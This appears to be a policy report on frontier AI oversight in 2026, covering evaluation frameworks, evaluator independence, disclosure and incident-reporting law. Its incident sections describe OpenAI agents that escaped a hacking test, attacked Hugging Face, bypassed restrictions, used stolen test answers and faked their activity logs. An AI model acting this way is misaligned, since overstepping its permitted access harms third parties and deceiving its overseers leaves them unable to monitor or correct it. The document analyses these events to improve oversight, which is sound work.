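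Officials completed the testing framework in early August. It covers voluntary tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House didn't publish it. CBS News found that it was still secret on 10 September, and The Information reported that it was still secret in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

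In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico, whose sources traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out on 22 September. If AISI has to wait until after a launch, it loses the period when its findings could most easily change the product.

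### A licence without published rules

Commentators with different politics have described the American system as effectively a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, worries that an administration could secretly favour allies or punish opponents when it decides who gets a model early. It notes that the administration was already in court with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as another case of broad executive discretion.

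The government's power to restrict a model is less controversial than how it has used that power. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though the article calls the June action arbitrary.

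Under published rules, Anthropic could have known before launch what would make the government object. The company found that weaker models could write the same attack code, so a rule that accounted for existing tools might have led to a different decision, or at least an argument about evidence.

Another weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants the government to publish criteria for becoming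 a trusted partner.

This would keep dangerous details secret while adding a second opinion. But the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because many work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might be good at finding technical errors in the benchmark but less willing to object to a politically convenient decision.

### Influence without a veto

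Most outside reviewers can't stop a release, but some have changed how a developer prepared for one. When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it invited outside experts to review its attempt to build the most dangerous version of the model. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computing power and skills to repeat that work. Over several weeks, the reviewers examined the methods and results and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process in response, and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others.

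This worked because the review took place before the decision, the reviewers had enough detail to criticise the method, and OpenAI had to explain its refusals in public. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose. Advice to improve an experiment is much easier to accept than advice to cancel a launch, and there is less evidence that a reviewer without legal power can get one cancelled.

An outside evaluator that could veto a release would face intense pressure from the company and its investors, and might hesitate to criticise a model when billions of dollars could depend on each criticism. It could also be wrong. A regulator that answers to the courts is better suited to hold a veto than a small non-profit working under contract, and the regulator can use the evaluator's findings as evidence.

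### How much to reveal

When a company hides the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's verdict. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten is too dangerous to release, and that an evaluator approves 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. Its approval then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3.4%. If a weaker or less independent evaluator approves 90% of dangerous models, its approval lowers the chance only to 9.5%.

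Readers can't measure these rates, but they can check whether an evaluator ever disagrees with the company. METR's agreement with Anthropic about low risk is more credible because METR publicly faulted the February report and disputed the August threshold. An evaluator that had approved everything would deserve less trust, even if it had been right every time.

Full publication would carry risks too. Shevlane and colleagues warned that evidence of a new offensive ability could encourage others to pursue it, and cited the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Someone could also use a published set of dangerous test questions to train a model. And if competitors learn before a launch how capable a new model is, they may rush their own and spend less time on safety. Anthropic gave a version of this last concern as its reason for redacting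 METR's evidence. The reason is plausible, but it also fits the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge how much each explains the redactions without seeing the redacted text.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that what developers tell one another should depend on the type of finding. Developers would report unexpected alignment problems promptly, with only a general description of how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had crossed a high threshold and withhold the details until deployment. The same approach could work for other audiences. Regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality could receive the full assessment early, while the public received the thresholds, the reasoning and a description of what was left out, none of which would tell an attacker how to do anything.

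### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses its title phrase to describe the approach behind SB 53. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence about it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Rules written too early may entrench the wrong methods, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds to this dilemma by requiring disclosure now, which is meant to produce the evidence for later rules.

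The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step and says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Under the law, companies already write their own frameworks and publish their own summaries, but verification is less developed. As Kwon and Casper noted, the state can't independently check the summaries it receives about internal use.

Finding people to do the checking may be as hard as passing the laws. One of the Carnegie report's writers works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI. After finishing their work on the report, another writer joined Anthropic and a member of the report's advisory group joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it shows how few experts there are and how often they move between the companies and the organisations that scrutinise them. SB 813's verification organisations will probably have to recruit from the same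 experts, so their rules on conflicts of interest will matter as much as their technical standards.

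## How is incident reporting meant to work?

Incident reporting is meant to make sure that developers tell others when something goes wrong with a model. Outside reviewers mostly see a model around the time of its release, so people outside the company may not find out about a problem that occurs later, or during a test no reviewer watched, unless the developer reports it.

The term "incident reporting" has narrowed since 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues used it to mean sharing worrying evaluation results with other developers and regulators. Under their proposal, a developer might report a model that deceived its monitor in a test, even if nothing had happened outside the laboratory. Most legal triggers for reporting now require actual harm, often death or injury. A report in the 2023 sense could reach other developers before any harm occurred, while they still had time to change their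 plans.

### What a report is for

The most urgent purpose of incident reporting is to warn others. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in to its systems four days before it learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI went public the next day, which gave other developers a reason to search their own records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

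Reports also help developers and regulators correct their risk assessments. If five developers each see one agent escape from a test, each may dismiss it as a fluke. A regulator that receives all five reports can see a pattern and ask whether the developers underestimated the risk of such escapes. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that companies know far more about the technology than governments do, and that evidence from real incidents can settle disagreements about how dangerous the technology is.

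A report can also help hold the developer to account by showing whether it followed its own rules and reacted in time. This purpose conflicts with the other two, because a company that expects punishment for what it reports has a reason to report less. Much of the argument over reporting rules is about this conflict.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The EU Code of Practice uses a different term, "serious incident", and sets shorter deadlines for some kinds of harm than for others.

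| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
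| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A state oversight office | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | None required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | For breaching the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

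A Californian report can be very short. The law's text on Counsel Stack lists four items: the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. In the Hugging Face case, an early report could have left out nearly everything important, because investigators took weeks to establish how many agents had taken part and how they had communicated.

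The EU Code requires a company to describe the chain of events, the harm, its response and the root cause. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days.

California also lets the public report incidents. The emergency office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Someone in Hugging Face's position could alert the state, but would struggle to explain why the event qualified without knowing whose model was responsible or what had happened at the developer.

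California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The public sees only the yearly summary, which goes to the governor and the legislature. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymised summary may have to be vague to avoid identifying one of them.

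### The Hugging Face break-in under California law

SB 53 counts any of the following as a critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
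4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July events don't fit the first category, because nobody stole or altered the weights and nobody was hurt. They don't fit the second either, because the break-in fell far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

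The third category comes closer to covering the incident. OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the company's wishes and attacked another company, which most people would call a loss of control. But the law also requires death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

That leaves the fourth category, which Arnold and Llerena break into three conditions. All three must hold.

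The first condition is deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met it by bypassing restrictions and using stolen answers in the test. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve their tasks, without trying to hide anything. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, later reported METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception more likely, because faking a log looks much more like an attempt to mislead than taking an unexpected route to an answer does.

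Arnold and Llerena consider the second condition, which concerns the setting, arguably met. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking ability within a closed environment, not to test whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company. A broader exemption for anything that happens during an evaluation would have excluded the break-in.

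The requirement that an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July agents did both. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far from an event that might kill dozens of people. They also note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, which makes it hard to say when an increase in risk is material.

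Whether the break-in qualifies for reporting depends partly on what "demonstrates" means. If the break-in itself had to make a catastrophe more likely, it probably doesn't qualify. If it only had to reveal that the models were more dangerous than OpenAI had thought, the case for reporting is much stronger, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that no human ordered. The second reading is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but it still leaves unclear how large an increase in risk counts as material.

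The California Office of Emergency Services concluded that the incident wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings later that month, so the public evidence of deception was weaker when he spoke. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, still described the legal position as unclear.

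Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach. The law requires reporting only once there is a finding that a model was deceptive or that the event reveals a greater risk, but someone has to investigate the incident to learn either. A company that hasn't found out enough can therefore decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

### Whether an earlier report could have helped

On 21 July, OpenAI told the public what its agents had done, one day after it linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report the break-in would therefore not have informed the public much sooner, though it might have produced a fuller account. A duty to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, might have mattered more, because OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July.

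The table applies three deadlines to the dates in OpenAI's account, on the assumption that each event was reportable and that the deadlines ran from the day staff saw it.

| What staff had found | 15-day deadline | 72-hour deadline | 24-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: an alert traced to the hacking test | 12 July | 30 June | 28 June |
| 5 July: agents in control of an internal service | 20 July | 8 July | 6 July |
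| 20 July: agents linked to the break-in | 4 August | 23 July | 21 July |

Reports on both early warnings would not have been due until after the break-in began if the deadline had been 15 days. With a 72-hour deadline, the first report would have arrived eleven days before the break-in and the second three days before.

To write a report in June, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the security alert was serious, and the question might have reached somebody who understood the agents' messages to one another. The report would not have stopped the test by itself, because the state had no power to order a halt and a few lines about the alert might have meant little to an emergency official.

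### Proposals for broader reporting

Arnold and Llerena would make the most serious events, such as theft of a model or loss of control, reportable even if they cause no harm. They also want the duty to report to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an event. An unexpected event could qualify, as could one that reveals a failure of safeguards or an advanced ability in biology or hacking. Since an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine a year later, they want an agency to have the power to revise the list of reportable events.

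That would bring the law closer to the 2023 meaning, in which a test result alone could be worth reporting. But "unexpected" is vague, and a developer could claim to have expected almost anything. The agency would need to publish examples, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain more information. Outsiders judging the Hugging Face break-in needed to know how strong the test environment was, what instructions and rewards the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. The last question turned out to be especially important. Because a regulator can't list every such question in advance, Arnold and Llerena would also give authorities investigative powers.

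In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to change the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. If a reporting duty begins only when a developer discovers an incident, companies that don't look for incidents have an advantage, which mandatory monitoring would reduce.

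OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits. The warning of 5 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own services, fits only if someone recognised that the agents could do the same to an outsider. An agent that vandalised another company's website without touching confidential data might not count.

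Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives because it had opposed California's first attempt at such a law and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the request anyway, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

California's government went further in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations of a state report on AI safety:

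- expand safety incident reporting;
- set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- require verified plans for containing or shutting down a model, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

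Under SB 53, the emergency office can mainly pass incident reports on and count them. If the state could also order a shutdown, a report filed within hours might prevent further harm, and the case for short deadlines would be much stronger.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would turn many of these recommendations into law. In *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), she explains that the bill would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally.

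The bill would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This would affect both the second category of incident and the fourth, on deceptive models, which also depends on catastrophic risk. It is much easier to argue that a deceptive hacking agent might seriously hurt one person than that it might hurt more than 50.

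In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 and expects lawmakers to fix its technical problems. The bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model tenfold, to 10^25 operations, so more developers would have to report. But Congress could block such a law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

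### The case for narrow rules

Broad rules could produce so many reports that officials would struggle to find the serious ones. Suppose that developers together run 20 million agent sessions a day, and that one session in a million involves a minor boundary violation. They would file about 7,300 reports a year. If ten of those described a serious new danger, officials would have to find them among thousands about minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file. The emergency office has defended the narrowness of the current law on similar grounds. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

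How much this matters depends on what each report requires. Thousands of short entries in a standard format are easy to sort and count, but thousands of full investigations would overwhelm both the companies and the state. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad coverage for brief reports and narrower coverage for demanding ones. A company could send periodic summaries of less urgent events. In an emergency, it could file a simple notice first and a full account after containing the problem. Reporting in two stages would make AB 1's 24-hour deadline more practical, because a developer rarely understands an incident after one day.

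Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a candid report may help a prosecutor, a victim's lawyer or a competitor. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and a company in that position will want its lawyers to check every sentence. If a wider duty to report did not protect honest mistakes, companies might write less down or treat every unclear event as outside the rules. But complete protection would let a negligent company avoid the consequences by reporting the incident.

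Reports can also expose security details. An account of how an agent escaped may describe a flaw that other companies haven't fixed, and a state database of such accounts would attract hackers. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, which helps keep those details from the public but doesn't protect the database from hackers. Leaving technical details out of the initial report would reduce the damage from a theft.

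Small companies may also find broad rules harder to afford. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that OpenAI's proposals could give OpenAI a "moat" against newer rivals, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His concern applies mostly to the cost of staff and monitoring systems, since filling in a short form costs little.

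Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on different grounds, arguing that requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of fixed technical measures leaves companies free to experiment and gives policymakers the information to improve the rules later. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements too early but a poor one for narrow reporting triggers, because a law meant to gather evidence isn't doing so if the best-known AI incident of the year falls outside it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie report supports California's general approach, also want the state to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

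*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the thinking behind SB 53 before California passed the law, recommended adverse event reporting, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The term comes from medicine, where an adverse event can be worth reporting before anyone knows what caused it.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, might not have avoided the problem either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It included models acting on their own without a user's request, and did not require injury. But it did require that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection about scale.

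### Near misses in aviation

Supporters of near-miss reporting often point to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

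The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. The space agency NASA runs the system, so the people who read the reports have no power to punish anyone. They remove names and other identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.

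People also have a personal reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

An AI reporting system could use several of these features, such as sending reports to a body with no enforcement role and giving companies leniency for honest mistakes that they report quickly. SB 53 offers neither, since the emergency office that receives the reports may share them with other parts of government, and the section on reporting promises no leniency.

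AI incident reporting differs from aviation reporting in who files the report. A pilot who makes a mistake knows about it, can report it without asking the airline, and wants to keep a licence. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is an engineer who sees a strange alert, but the company has the legal duty to report. SB 53's whistleblower protections help some employees go to the authorities, but only about dangers more serious than a typical aviation near miss.

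Anonymity is also much harder to preserve in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft on the same routes, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a published report describes a new kind of agent escaping from a hacking test, other researchers may guess which company ran the test. Some details that would explain the failure, such as how the company trained the model, are trade secrets. Airlines have much less to lose by telling one another about a confusing chart.

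Unlike aircraft, AI models may also hide their failures, as the agents did when they faked their logs. A lack of reports could therefore mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed, so near-miss reporting works only if developers monitor their models well. It may still be worth having, because in both the Hugging Face break-in and the United near miss, the first people to see the danger passed on too little of what they knew to people who could have prevented the harm.

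### Voluntary reporting and its gaps

Companies can share warnings without a law requiring it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Engineers who build similar models can understand a technical warning faster than a state official, and may be willing to tell one another things they wouldn't publish. But this doesn't inform the public, and a company can withhold anything that would embarrass it or help a rival.

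In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Shared alerts might spread warnings across borders faster than separate national laws would, but each signatory decides which incidents are serious enough to share.

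Public databases take reports from anyone. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm, mostly from news articles, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of news coverage. Researchers can use them to find failures that recur across products, but not to calculate how often a failure happens, because a rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested. Events inside companies seldom appear unless somebody discloses them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and that the incident became public only months later through Reuters.

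Reports are also hard to compare. Matias and Zhang point out that no standard exists for describing an AI incident or analysing it afterwards. One company might count an attack by 700 agents as a single incident and another as 700. A simple count could also make a company with good monitoring look worse than one that misses most of its failures.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in incident reporting, because their developers usually have no usage records to search after an incident. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might learn about it from news reports.

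Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that host a model or build agents with it. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, what tools it has and where it is used, as well as by how much computing went into training it. This would include many smaller organisations with few legal or technical staff, so they also want reporting to be cheap and easy. It would still miss the people most likely to cause deliberate harm, who will not report themselves. In those cases, the first useful report will usually come from a victim or a security company, and the authorities need a way to receive it even when nobody yet knows which model was involved.
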